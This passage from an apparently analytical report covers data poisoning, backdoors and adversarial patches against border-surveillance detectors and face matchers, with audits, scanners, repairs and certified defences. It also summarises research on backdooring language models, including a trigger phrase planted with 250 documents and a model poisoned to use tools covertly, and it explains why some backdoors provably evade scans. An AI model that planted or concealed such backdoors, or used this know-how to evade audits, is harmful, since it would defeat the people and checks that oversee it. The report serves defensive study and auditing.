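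The result is worrying, but it rests on nine videos, whose 17,100 frames are far from independent of one another. The trigger also appeared in 1.5% of the training pictures, so it isn't rare. A detector with a backdoor like this would sometimes miss innocent people. A tester who examined misses by type of scene might notice, although a single score averaged over dozens of object classes would barely change.

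Liu, Qiao and colleagues use an everyday object as the trigger and assume that the attacker is a malicious model provider with complete control of training. In their comparison, an older *BadNets*-style backdoor meant to change the class of every object succeeded 85% of the time when the trigger appeared in the same part of the picture as in training, but averaged only about 4% across the whole picture. Their method overcomes much of this problem by training on many views, sizes and positions of the object. However, it requires poisoning 30% to 70% of the training pictures, which a model supplier can do in private but a contractor who delivers data for inspection probably can't.

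### Face models

A backdoored face matcher would be more useful to an attacker than a morph, because it could fail at every gate that uses it, while a morph corrupts only one passport. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) describes how such a model may mistake anyone wearing the trigger, which can be make-up, a hat or glasses, for a person the attacker has chosen. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) also treat ordinary worn items as the realistic triggers in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*.

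Face matching represents each face as a vector, and the trigger moves the wearer's vector close to the chosen person's. At a passport gate, the attacker would still need that person's passport, because the gate compares the traveller with the photograph in the document. A different backdoor could move the wearer's vector away from those of their own earlier photographs, so that a watch-list search misses them. An agency should test for these two attacks separately, since a model may be safe against one but not the other.

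The check for masks and replayed photographs is also a trained model. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) demonstrates that an attacker can poison it so that it accepts a fake face as genuine. At a gate, a poisoned check could let a mask through even if the face matcher that runs after it works perfectly. Research on this is limited, according to the study.

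### Why the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share

Adding clean data may not weaken a poisoning attack, because recent experiments mostly suggest that the effect depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the dataset. If an attacker has slipped in 300 pictures, increasing the dataset from 30,000 to 3 million cuts the poisoned share from 1% to 0.01%, but the model still trains on all 300.

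In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

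The formula for a backdoor suggests why. Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so they give the model no evidence against the rule linking the trigger to a special answer. Adding a million more clean examples leaves the rule just as useful for reducing the loss on the poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model must train on poisoned data for a certain number of steps before it learns the rule, but they haven't established this.

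The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs varies with the task. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs on a language model with 4 billion parameters, where the attacker's goal was to make the model use software tools covertly. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Clean data helped the attacker by teaching the model to behave normally without the trigger. Of the 36 successfully backdoored models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 misbehaved on at most 2% of ordinary requests.

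The table sets these results beside three experiments on images.

| Study | Model | Poisoned examples | Share of training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Language models | 250 | As low as 0.00016% | Backdoor worked at every model size |
| *SilentCall* | Language model | Under 750 | Up to 49% | Backdoor never took hold |
| Carlini and colleagues | Model that matches pictures with captions | 1,000 | 0.00025% | Chosen picture misidentified 60% of the time |
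| Zhao and colleagues | Object detectors | 1,779 | 1.5% | Backdoor worked over 95% of the time in video |
| Liezenga and colleagues | Object detectors | Fewer than 600 | 40% | False answer 35–52% of the time, perhaps not because of the patch |

In the two detector studies, the attack with more poisoned pictures worked better, even though they made up a far smaller share of the training data. This fits the pattern, but the studies used different triggers and datasets, so it is only weak evidence. Carlini and colleagues provide better evidence that poisoning a tiny share of the data can be enough to attack a model that handles images, although their attack was targeted and had no trigger.

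Many image experiments can't show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data, because they change the share while keeping the dataset the same size. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), which tests models that answer questions about pictures, image triggers that worked poorly at a poisoning rate of 1% worked well at about 5%. The higher rate also meant about five times as many poisoned examples, so either the number or the share could explain the result. To separate the two, a researcher has to add clean data while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed, as Souly and colleagues did.

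The figure of 250 poisoned documents comes from language models and can't be treated as a safety limit for a border detector. A trigger phrase is always the same string of characters, but an object looks different on camera as distance, angle and light change, so a detector may need more examples to learn it. A detector also has to locate objects as well as name them, and making it miss one object is a different task from making a language model produce gibberish. However, detector training usually goes through the same pictures many times, which helps the attacker by giving each poisoned picture more influence than a document used only once to train a language model.

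Border datasets are far smaller than the text collections used for language models. In a set of 5,000 thermal images, 250 poisoned ones would make up 5%, and a person checking a random sample of 100 would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one. They might not recognise it as poisoned, particularly if its label were correct. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, so a developer who adapts a poisoned general-purpose model with clean border footage may accidentally remove part of the effect.

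A useful figure for planning is the number of examples one person could contribute. A contractor who labels 2% of a million pictures controls 20,000 of them, more than enough for any attack in the table. An agency can limit that number by dividing the work among annotators and checking each one's output separately.

### When a tower learns from its operators

Operators of a surveillance system dismiss some alerts and act on others, and a developer may be tempted to use those decisions as ready-made labels for training the next model. Shephard Media's *New Anduril extended range sensor deployed at US–Mexican border* relays Anduril's claim that its long-range tower "constantly processes and trains algorithms at the edge". If towers adjust their own models in the field, people in front of the camera can influence those models, but the claim may also be loose marketing language for ordinary software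 updates. US rules for high-impact government AI require a way for users to submit feedback, according to FedScoop, but that feedback isn't necessarily used for retraining.

No public case shows anyone shifting a border model through operator feedback, so what follows is inference. Take a fictional tower that has raised 100 alerts over one kind of scene, of which agents confirmed 60 as illegal crossings. A model trained on those decisions would give a similar scene a score of about 0.60, for the same reason that a model trained on 30% wrong labels settles at 0.70. Now people begin to produce the same scene lawfully, and operators correctly dismiss each alert. After n harmless repetitions, the score is about

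60 / (100 + n).

If the system shows operators only alerts that score at least 0.30, they stop seeing the scene after 101 repetitions, when its score falls to 60/201, just under 0.30. At five harmless groups a night, this would take three weeks. Operators would have dismissed every alert correctly, and nobody would have broken into the system. Hikers or ranch workers could have the same effect unintentionally.

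The calculation assumes that the model can't distinguish the harmless groups from the others, gives old and new examples equal weight, and is retrained without anyone reviewing the data. An attacker would also have to guess which features the model uses and pay people to appear on camera night after night. For a smuggling group, jamming a drone or sending a decoy looks much easier. A hostile state might have the patience for such an attack, and a careless developer could produce the same result by accident.

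How the software records a dismissal can make the damage worse. An operator who clicks "false alarm" may mean that the object was a cow, or that it was a person with every right to be there. If the developer turns both into the label "no person", the object detector itself learns to overlook people. Separate buttons for "not a person" and "person, no action needed" would prevent this error.

The loop also tends to sustain itself. Operators can correct only the alerts they see, so once a type of scene falls below the alert threshold, real crossings of that type produce no alerts for them to correct. The next round of training then contains no new evidence against the mistake, unless the agency also has people label a random sample of footage that raised no alert.

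## Finding poisoned data and hidden backdoors

A poisoned model can pass an ordinary accuracy test, so an auditor has to look for the tampering itself. It makes sense to start with the records and files, which take little effort to check, then examine the images and labels, and scan the trained model last. An agency that receives only a finished model, without its training data, can do little more than verify the file and scan it.

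| Step | What it can find | What it can't find |
|---|---|---|
| Record provenance | Footage, labels or models from an unknown source | Dishonest work by a trusted source |
| Verify signatures and hashes | Files that someone changed after the supplier released them | Anything already wrong in the original |
| Check a random sample of labels | Widespread wrong labels | Rare poison, and poisoned images with correct labels |
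| Look for unusual groups of images | Images that share a patch or an odd link between picture and label | Triggers that blend into ordinary scenes |
| Scan the trained model | Backdoors similar to those the scanner's developers tested | Unfamiliar triggers, and some backdoors that provably resist every practical scan |

If any step turns up a problem, the agency has to choose between repairing the model and retraining it.

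### Records, hashes and signatures

A useful provenance record traces every image to a camera and a date, and every label to the person who drew it. It also lists the pretrained model the developer started from, the version of the training code, the source of the random numbers used in training, and every later update or compression of the model.

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single pixel in an image changes its hash, so an auditor who recorded the hash on delivery can tell later whether anyone has altered the file. If the hash is stored beside the file, an intruder can replace both. A digital signature prevents this, because only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid one. Smith and Ingram recommend hashes or signatures for pretrained models, along with audits of outside contributions and tests in an isolated environment.

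Neither check shows whether the original was already poisoned. If an annotator mislabels 300 images before the labelling company signs the dataset, the signature will still be valid. Compressing a model also produces a new file, so the copy that runs on the tower needs its own hash and scan.

### How many images to check

If a share p of a large dataset is poisoned, the chance that a random sample of n images contains no poisoned images is (1 − p)ⁿ. If 0.1% of the images are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 will contain none of them about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and a sample of 3,000 will contain none about 5% of the time.

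Those figures apply when inspectors recognise every poisoned image they see. If they recognise only a share r of them, the chance of finding nothing rises to (1 − pr)ⁿ.

| Images checked | Chance of finding nothing if inspectors recognise all poisoned images | Chance if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 61% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 22% |
| 6,000 | 0.2% | 5% |

When the attacker leaves the labels correct, r may be close to zero, and a larger sample hardly helps. Smaller amounts of poison are also easy to miss. If a dataset of a million images contains 250 poisoned ones, a random sample of 3,000 has a 47% chance of including none of them.

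Honest labelling mistakes also make poisoned images harder to recognise. Suppose annotators get 2% of labels wrong by accident. If 0.1% of the images are poisoned, a sample of 3,000 will contain about 60 innocent errors and about three poisoned images. Counting the errors would tell the auditor almost nothing, so it is more useful to check whether some of them have something in common, such as the same annotator, the same site, or people labelled as background whenever a certain object is nearby.

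A random check of the whole dataset is also inefficient if the auditor already has a reason to distrust one batch. If 0.1% of the dataset is poisoned, and all the poisoned images are in a batch that makes up 1% of the dataset, then a tenth of that batch is poisoned. A random sample of 30 images from the batch would have a 96% chance of including at least one poisoned image.

### Searching for unusual groups of images

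Software such as *AutoDetect*, which Liezenga and colleagues built to find patches in training images, can narrow the search. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then redraws it. A network trained on ordinary photographs redraws ordinary scenes fairly well but tends to redraw artificial patches badly. AutoDetect measures the redrawing error in each small square of an image and flags the image if the largest error is unusually high compared with errors on clean pictures.

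The researchers tested *AutoDetect* on three datasets, in which each image appeared once clean and once with a digitally added patch. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *AutoDetect* scored between 0.94 and 0.97, including 0.94 on military vehicles, although its autoencoder was trained only on everyday photographs. It needed only 99 clean images of military vehicles to set the baseline for normal error.

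How well the method works depends on the size of the patch. In pictures 320 pixels wide, the standard version did little better than guessing on patches of 10 or 15 pixels. Using squares matched to a 15-pixel patch raised the AUC from 0.53 to 0.83, but an auditor wouldn't know the patch size in advance and would have to try several. Liezenga and colleagues don't expect the method to work well on poisoning without patches. An attack that changes only labels, like the one by Zhao and colleagues, would leave no patch to find.

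Even an imperfect filter can save inspectors a great deal of work. A hypothetical filter might catch 95% of poisoned images and wrongly flag 5% of clean ones. In a dataset of 100,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, it would flag 95 poisoned images and about 4,995 clean ones. About one flagged image in 54 would be poisoned, roughly 19 times the share in the whole dataset. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned image, inspectors would need to check about 160 flagged images, compared with about 3,000 chosen at random.

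Another approach is to train a model on the suspect data and examine its activations, the numbers that its internal units produce for each image. Suppose 1,000 image regions are labeled "background", but 40 of them show a person beside a trigger. The model learns to label all 1,000 as background, but it relies on different evidence for the 40, so their activations may form a separate cluster. Clustering can expose false labels even when nobody has edited the images. It can also pick out a harmless group, such as the only images taken in snow, so a person has to inspect the cluster.

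### Reconstructing the trigger from the model

If the agency has the trained model but not the data, it can try to work backwards to the trigger. The scanner starts with clean images and a suspected wrong answer t, then searches for the pattern δ that minimizes

average of L(f(x ⊕ δ; θ), t) + λ · size(δ),

where x ⊕ δ is a clean image with the pattern added and λ sets how strongly the search favours small patterns. Almost any model will give a wrong answer if the pattern covers enough of the picture. A backdoored model may do so with a very small one. If nine of ten classes need a pattern covering 20% of the image and the tenth needs only 2%, the tenth deserves suspicion.

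Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started in 2020. Research teams submitted scanners, and the organisers, including NIST, ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast, but works best when the model is small and the tester has similar models to compare it with. Trigger reconstruction takes more computing and was arguably the more successful method. The table gives its best AUC in selected rounds.

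| Round | Models scanned | Best AUC from trigger reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifiers | 0.91 |
| February 2021 | Image classifiers | 0.93 |
| August 2022 | Object detectors | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classifiers | 0.86 |
| February 2023 | Object detectors | 0.93 |
| February 2024 | Models that look for hackers' network traffic | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Language models | 1.00 |

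Object detectors were hard to scan because the scanner has to search for which object the trigger affects, which wrong class the detector then assigns it, and which of the many candidate boxes matter. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, but the limit was ten minutes. ODSCAN, developed for the programme, first picks the most likely pairs of true and false classes, then focuses on the boxes that respond most strongly, and it finished in a few hundred seconds. On 594 detectors, 290 of them backdoored, it was right 94% of the time, compared with 61% for scanners adapted from image classification.

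Many of the false alarms came from clean models. A detector can learn a bad shortcut without being poisoned, and a computed patch can then fool it more than half the time. The triggers that ODSCAN reconstructed from real backdoors often worked only 50% to 70% of the time, so a natural weakness and a planted backdoor can look alike. An attacker could exploit either one, so the distinction matters to a border agency mainly when assigning blame.

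The scores also depend on how closely the new model resembles those in the competition. Scanners that did well in one image-classification round often did badly on models from another. Changes to ordinary training settings, such as the number of passes through the data, could also make them less accurate. In the language-model round, four scanners had perfect scores against backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When testers gave them 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the worst of the four did about as well as guessing. Scanners in an earlier round lost little accuracy in a similar test, so less reliable backdoors don't always escape detection.

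If one in 100 supplied models has a backdoor, and a scanner correctly classifies 94% of backdoored models and 94% of clean ones, only about one in seven of its alarms will be correct. A clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.06%, provided the attack resembles those used to test the scanner.

### An attack on the whole scene

ODSCAN looks for a trigger that changes one class into another. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, found that ODSCAN doesn't reliably detect some newer attacks that disturb every object in view at once. Their own scanner, DistScan, examines the candidate boxes that a detector produces before it removes duplicates, and doesn't search for a trigger. On clean images, the candidates from a detector without a backdoor should show roughly the same mix of classes as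 its training labels, while backdoor training tends to shift that mix. If 70% of the training labels were people but only 50% of the candidates are, the model may need further inspection.

On 288 detectors of two designs, DistScan was right 97% of the time on average, 27 percentage points better than the best existing method that could be applied. That figure is somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the alarm threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the same models, and they tested only backdoors that almost completely disabled the detector. The method also needs the class counts of the training data. A dishonest supplier could report counts that match the model, so the agency should get the counts from its own copy of the labels if it has one.

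### Backdoors that no practical scan can find

Better scanners will not solve the whole problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find, assuming that certain problems used in cryptography are as hard as most experts believe. An efficient test is one whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

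The first construction in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" works on any classifier. The attacker builds a check into the model that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its digital signature. The check changes the model's answer only when the signature is valid, and only someone with the secret key can produce a valid one. A tester who submits inputs and reads the answers therefore can't find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. It doesn't guarantee that the signature check stays hidden from a tester who opens the model file.

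The second construction remains hidden even from a tester who has every parameter and all the training data. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer,

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))).

An honest trainer draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and then fits the weights wᵢ to the data. A dishonest trainer does the same but draws the random numbers from a source with a hidden pattern. Adding a secret key to the input x flips the sign of every cosine and therefore the answer. Telling the two sources apart would be as hard as solving some problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that newer kinds of encryption rely on.

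That network is much simpler than a tower's object detector, but *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result to a large class of deep networks. Models with and without the backdoor are so close statistically that even unlimited computing power would not reliably tell them apart. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs with unusually similar outputs. That could be serious for a face matcher, which accepts two photographs as a match when their vectors are close.

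The backdoors described by Goldwasser and colleagues would be harder to use at a border than to plant. To use one, an attacker has to change the exact numbers that enter the model, which someone walking past a surveillance tower can't do. An applicant who uploads a passport photograph has more control over those numbers, but resizing or compressing the file might destroy the changes that trigger the backdoor.

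### Why scanning can still catch poisoned data

The undetectable constructions require control over the training process or the model itself. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an annotator who can only supply false labels has far less power. Suppose 1,000 labelled examples are enough to teach a model a secret rule for recognising triggers. A defender with 1,000 such examples, correctly marked as trigger or no trigger, could learn the rule by running the same training. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard for the victim's training software, so the attack would fail.

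Kaneko tested this on four language models. When the secret rule was simple, the attackers' models applied it to new inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. With a cryptographically hard rule, both stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

The proof assumes that the defender has the full model and representative examples of the trigger, which an auditor usually lacks at the start. It also covers reconstructing the rule of a known backdoor, not detecting one. An agency still has good reason to save the footage after a suspicious miss, because those frames may be the trigger examples it needs.

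Physical triggers may also be easier to scan for. One TrojAI team's analysis suggests that a backdoored model differs more from a clean one when its trigger tolerates changes in appearance. However, GRASP, an adaptive attack developed in the same programme, trains a backdoor so that the usual search for a trigger fails.

### Repairing a suspect model

Pruning removes internal units that seem to support the backdoor, often because they barely activate on clean images. Fine-tuning trains the model further on trusted examples. Developers often combine the two because pruning can also remove useful units.

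TrojAI scored repairs by multiplying the share of the attack's success they removed by the share of normal accuracy they kept. A repair that cuts attack success from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 95% to 76% scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. In a test on image classifiers, simple pruning scored 0.52. After pruning, the attack still worked 24% of the time, and accuracy on clean images was 71% for backdoored models but only 51% for models without backdoors. Pruning a model that is only suspected of having a backdoor could therefore do more harm than the suspected attack.

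A method that corrects the model's activations while it runs scored at least 0.94 in the same test. It was trained on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, and compared each new image with 300 clean ones. An agency would have to build a similar collection of detectors to expect such results on a surveillance tower.

If a scanner has reconstructed the trigger, the developer can add it to clean images, keep the correct labels and train the model to ignore it. In models that match images with text, *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reduced attack success to below 10% this way. The repair works only on triggers similar to the one the scanner found, so a second backdoor with a different trigger could survive.

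Ordinary fine-tuning can also fail completely to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any neural network, using only one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but standard training leaves its parameters unchanged. It is therefore a warning sign if further training changes nothing at all.

Another option is to clean the model's inputs instead of changing the model. *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) blurs or otherwise damages each image in many ways, restores the copies with an image-generating model, and keeps the detections that recur across them. Real objects usually survive this process more consistently than triggers do. In one test on everyday photographs, a backdoor had reduced the detector's score for finding and naming objects to 0.4 out of 100. Cleaning raised the score to 52 and cut the attack's success rate to 1.5%.

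Processing many copies of every frame would strain a tower's small computer and might erase distant people. In a trial with one kind of blur, the score dropped from 78 to 43, and restoration raised it only to 52. Cleaning inputs may be more practical for rechecking a few recorded crossings while the agency prepares a new model.

### Retraining from trusted data

Reese and colleagues consider complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem. Retraining the model removes the need to prove that the old backdoor is gone, but it costs more and has its own risks.

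| Option | Main cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Prune or fine-tune | A small trusted dataset and some lost accuracy | Part of the backdoor, or a second one, survives |
| Clean every input | Extra computing for every frame | The trigger survives cleaning, or small targets disappear |
| Retrain from an outside pretrained model | A trusted border dataset and moderate computing | The pretrained model has its own backdoor |
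| Retrain from scratch | A much larger trusted dataset and more computing | The audit missed some poison, or someone tampered with the training process |

Checking the labels is likely to take the most work. At 30 seconds per image, an audit of 3,000 images takes 25 hours, and checking all 100,000 images in a dataset takes about 833 hours, or 21 working weeks for one person. A full check is hard to justify on a vague suspicion, but it is fairly little work for a model that will run on hundreds of towers. If the provenance record shows that the poisoned data came from one annotator, the agency may be able to discard that person's work and keep the rest.

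Repair makes sense when the agency needs a working model quickly, has found a specific trigger, and can keep people watching the video in the meantime. If a dishonest supplier controlled the training, retraining elsewhere is safer, because the supplier could have planted a backdoor that no scan will detect and no repair will remove. Reverting to an earlier version helps only if that version came from different data and a different training process.

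The new training run also needs protection. In the second construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker tampered only with the random numbers, so they suggest that the client supply those numbers itself. The agency should also run the code on computers it controls and keep the suspect model in isolated storage. If investigators later find the trigger, the agency can use that model to test whether its scanner would have detected it.

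## Making detectors harder to deceive

A detector with clean training data and no backdoor can still miss a person whose clothing has a pattern designed to fool it. Developers can make such attacks harder by training the detector on them, by cleaning each picture before it reaches the detector, or by running the detector on many partly covered copies of the picture. Each method helps against some attacks, but many published defences failed once an attacker knew how they worked.

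### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the pictures as they are. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the most damaging altered version of each picture. It looks for the parameters θ that minimize the average, over all training pictures x, of

max L(f(x + δ; θ), y), with δ chosen from S,

where S is the set of changes that the developer wants the model to withstand. For each picture, the software searches for the change δ that raises the loss most, then adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the altered picture. The worst change depends on θ, so the search has to start again as the model improves.

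The developer has to choose S, how much effort to put into each search, and how many unaltered pictures to include in training. A ten-step search adds ten passes through the model for every normal one, so training takes roughly eleven times as long.

*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) brought the computation needed close to that of ordinary training by using each pass both to update the model and to improve the attack. Its altered pictures combine small, strong patches where the model is most sensitive with faint changes across the whole picture. The table gives average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that combines misses and false reports, for the detector Faster R-CNN. The attacks were tailored to each defence.

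| Training | Clean pictures | Adversarial patch | AdvTexture clothing | AdvCaT clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96 | 37 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| With square patches only | Not given | 35 | 2 | 1 |
| With faint changes to the whole picture | 96 | 56 | 31 | 40 |
| With both, concentrated on sensitive areas | 95 | 78 | 60 | 56 |

Training on square patches alone gave almost no protection against adversarial clothing, and it didn't even help against a patch computed by another method. When Li and colleagues doubled the width of the training patches, the score against AdvTexture fell from 51 to 25. They suspect that a large patch covers so much of the person that the model has too little left to learn from.

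The protection also varied between detectors. With the same method, the transformer-based DN-DETR scored 57 against AdvCaT but only 17 against AdvTexture. The clothing scores come from computer-rendered people. The physical evidence is four videos, in which the trained model detected the wearer in most frames.

### Adversarial training for thermal cameras

*Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) adapts adversarial training to thermal images. The method uses the order of brightness among objects, such as whether people usually appear warmer than cars. This order tends to survive small changes to the image, so the method weights each training image according to how consistent the detector's predictions are with it. It also gives more weight to images in which the order is normally stable.

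On one collection of street scenes, the method's best version of YOLOv8 scored between 67 and 71 under five attacks, compared with 8 to 13 for an ordinary YOLOv8. However, the score fell from 82 to 74 on clean pictures and from 57 to 52 on blurred ones. The drop on blurred pictures is a concern for tower cameras, because heat haze can blur their view. The attacks made small digital changes to the whole picture, so these scores don't predict how well the detector would work against clothing designed to fool it. On a hot afternoon at a border, the ground may also be warmer than a person, reversing the usual temperature difference.

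A smaller experiment by Hu, Guo and colleagues used a thermal patch, though only in software. Their pattern hid people from an ordinary YOLOv3 detector 86% of the time. After the team retrained the detector on examples of the attack, the same pattern worked 28% of the time, and a new pattern computed against the retrained detector worked 37% of the time. Retraining helped, but a tester who reused only the old pattern would have overestimated the benefit.

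Adversarial training can cause more misses than it prevents, because it can make a detector less accurate on ordinary images. Suppose it cuts a surveillance tower's miss rate from 80% to 30% for people wearing patterns computed to fool the detector, but raises the rate from 5% to 10% for everyone else. Total misses fall only if more than one person in 11 wears such a pattern. An agency might still accept the extra misses because it worries most about people who prepare an attack, but it should first measure both rates with its own staged crossings.

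### Masking and repainting suspicious regions

Another approach leaves the detector unchanged and removes the patch from the picture. SAC trains a second network to mark the patch's pixels, then blanks them. Jedi looks for areas with unusually random detail. NutNet uses an autoencoder, as AutoDetect does for training images, and covers the parts that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine such methods and two certified ones on 94 kinds of patch, using 11 detectors. Without a defence, the average score for finding people was 31. NutNet raised it to 77, and PAD and NAPGuard to 76. NutNet took about 70 milliseconds per picture, while PAD took about 30 seconds, which is too slow for live video.

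NAPGuard located the patches most accurately, but NutNet did more to restore detection, so a vendor's patch-detection rate is a poor guide to how well its system detects people. PAD did worse than many other defences in a physical trial at 3 to 9 metres because it often mistook people for patches and removed them from the image. A border tower with this fault could miss innocent people in unusual clothes.

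How well these methods work also depends on the patches their developers used. SAC scored only 4 against one type of patch. After Zheng and colleagues retrained it on their much larger collection, it scored 71, even though the training set didn't include that type. The same retraining raised the score of another method, Ad-YOLO, only from 18 to 22.

*DisPatch* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) repaints the picture instead of blanking parts of it. It divides the picture into a checkerboard and uses an image-generating model to redraw the black squares from the white ones, then the white squares from the black. Redrawing usually changes an adversarial patch more than its surroundings, so *DisPatch* uses the redrawn version where the picture changed most and keeps the original pixels everywhere else.

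This defense raised the score on attacked pictures from 69 to 89, averaged over three detectors and three attacks, and the score on clean pictures rose from 94 to 95. In videos of a person with a printed patch, the attack's success rate against YOLOv3 fell from 80–100% to 17–26%. However, Ma and colleagues used a confidence threshold of 0.9, which raises all of these success rates.

The method has a weakness at long range. It always treats some part of the picture as suspicious, even if there is no patch, and it repaints a version only 512 pixels wide. A person 17 pixels tall in a frame 1,920 pixels wide would be less than 5 pixels tall in that version. They could fit inside one 16-pixel square, and the software might replace them with empty ground. Testers should check distant walkers in ordinary clothes before they try any patches.

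### A guarantee against one patch

A certified defence can work without recognising the patch. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) divides the picture with vertical and horizontal lines. For each line, it makes two copies of the picture, each with a different side covered, and runs the detector on both. If the covered side contains the whole patch, the patch can't affect what the detector finds in that copy.

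Take a picture 100 pixels wide with vertical lines at 25, 50 and 75. A person stands between pixels 40 and 70.

| Patch position | Cover that hides the patch but not the whole person | Part of the person left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42–48 | Everything left of 50 | Two-thirds | Guaranteed, if the detector recognises a person from this part |
| 60–66 | Everything right of 50 | One-third | Guaranteed only if this smaller part is enough |
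| 47–53 | None | None | No guarantee |

In the last row, the patch lies across the middle line, and every cover that hides the patch also hides the person. Using more lines, including horizontal ones, leaves fewer patch positions where this happens. The person counts as certified only if the defence works for every patch position in the threat model.

The software then has to remove duplicate boxes without letting the attacker delete the good one. It drops a box found on a covered copy only if a box from the full picture covers more than a share τ of it. If m is the box from the covered copy and g the person's true box, the final output is certain to cover more than this share of the person's box:

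(τ × area of m − area of m outside g) / area of g.

With τ = 0.6, if the person's true box covers 100 units and the found box covers 50 units entirely inside it, the guaranteed share is 30%. If 30 or more of the found box's 50 units lay outside the true box instead, there would be no guarantee.

In the main tests, Xiang and colleagues counted a detection as a success if its box overlapped the object at all and had the right label. That is a low standard for drawing boxes, but a tower can raise a useful alarm from a partial detection. They tested a square patch covering 1% of the picture and set the confidence threshold so that the detector found 80% of objects in clean photographs. The better of their two detectors guaranteed detection of 68% of objects when the patch was far from the object, 55% when it was close, and 22.5% when it could be on the object itself. The score on clean pictures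 fell only from 94 to 93.

The 22.5% figure applies to a smuggler who wears the patch, so the guarantee is weakest in the case that matters most to a border agency. It doesn't extend to whole-body clothing, because any cover that hides the clothing also hides most of the wearer. The percentages come from labelled test photographs, and an operator can't use them to tell whether a particular live frame is safe.

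Defending against several patches is much harder. When Xiang and colleagues allowed two smaller patches on the object, the guarantee covered only 5% of objects in a test on 200 photographs. In tests by Ma and colleagues, where most pictures contained several patches, ObjectSeeker's average score under attack was 50, compared with 69 for the undefended detectors. A group of walkers who each wear a patch could cause the same failure.

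Newer certified methods, such as *CertMask* (2025) and *MRCert* (2026), also use masking. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes software guaranteed to flag every harmful patched version of a certified picture. A flag doesn't recover the right answer, but it could prompt an operator to look at the video.

### Why strong results collapsed

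Computed attacks usually follow the gradient of the loss. A defence can make the gradient useless, for example by rounding pixel values or adding randomness, without removing the model's weaknesses. The usual attack then fails, so the defence looks stronger than it is.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They replaced the steps that blocked the gradient with smooth approximations and averaged over the randomness, which defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 13 more defences, even though the developers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. Many of those tests had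 targeted only one part of the defence or used a poorly chosen loss function.

The problem persists in recent work on object detectors. Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks can "substantially bypass existing defenses", with SAC among the easiest to defeat. PAD held up better, which they attribute to its complex model making gradients hard to optimize. They give a similar explanation for DIFFender, which uses a random image generator. Athalye and colleagues found false security under these conditions, so the results for PAD and DIFFender may partly reflect attacks that were too weak.

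Two studies suggest that NAPGuard protects Faster R-CNN much less when the attacker knows about it. In the main tests by Zheng and colleagues, the patches were not designed to defeat NAPGuard, and it raised the average score from 46 to 86. Li and colleagues attacked the detector and NAPGuard together, and NAPGuard raised the score only from 37 to 47. The comparison is rough because the studies used different patches and test pictures. Against AdvTexture clothing, none of the ten methods that Li and colleagues tested without adversarial training scored above 6.

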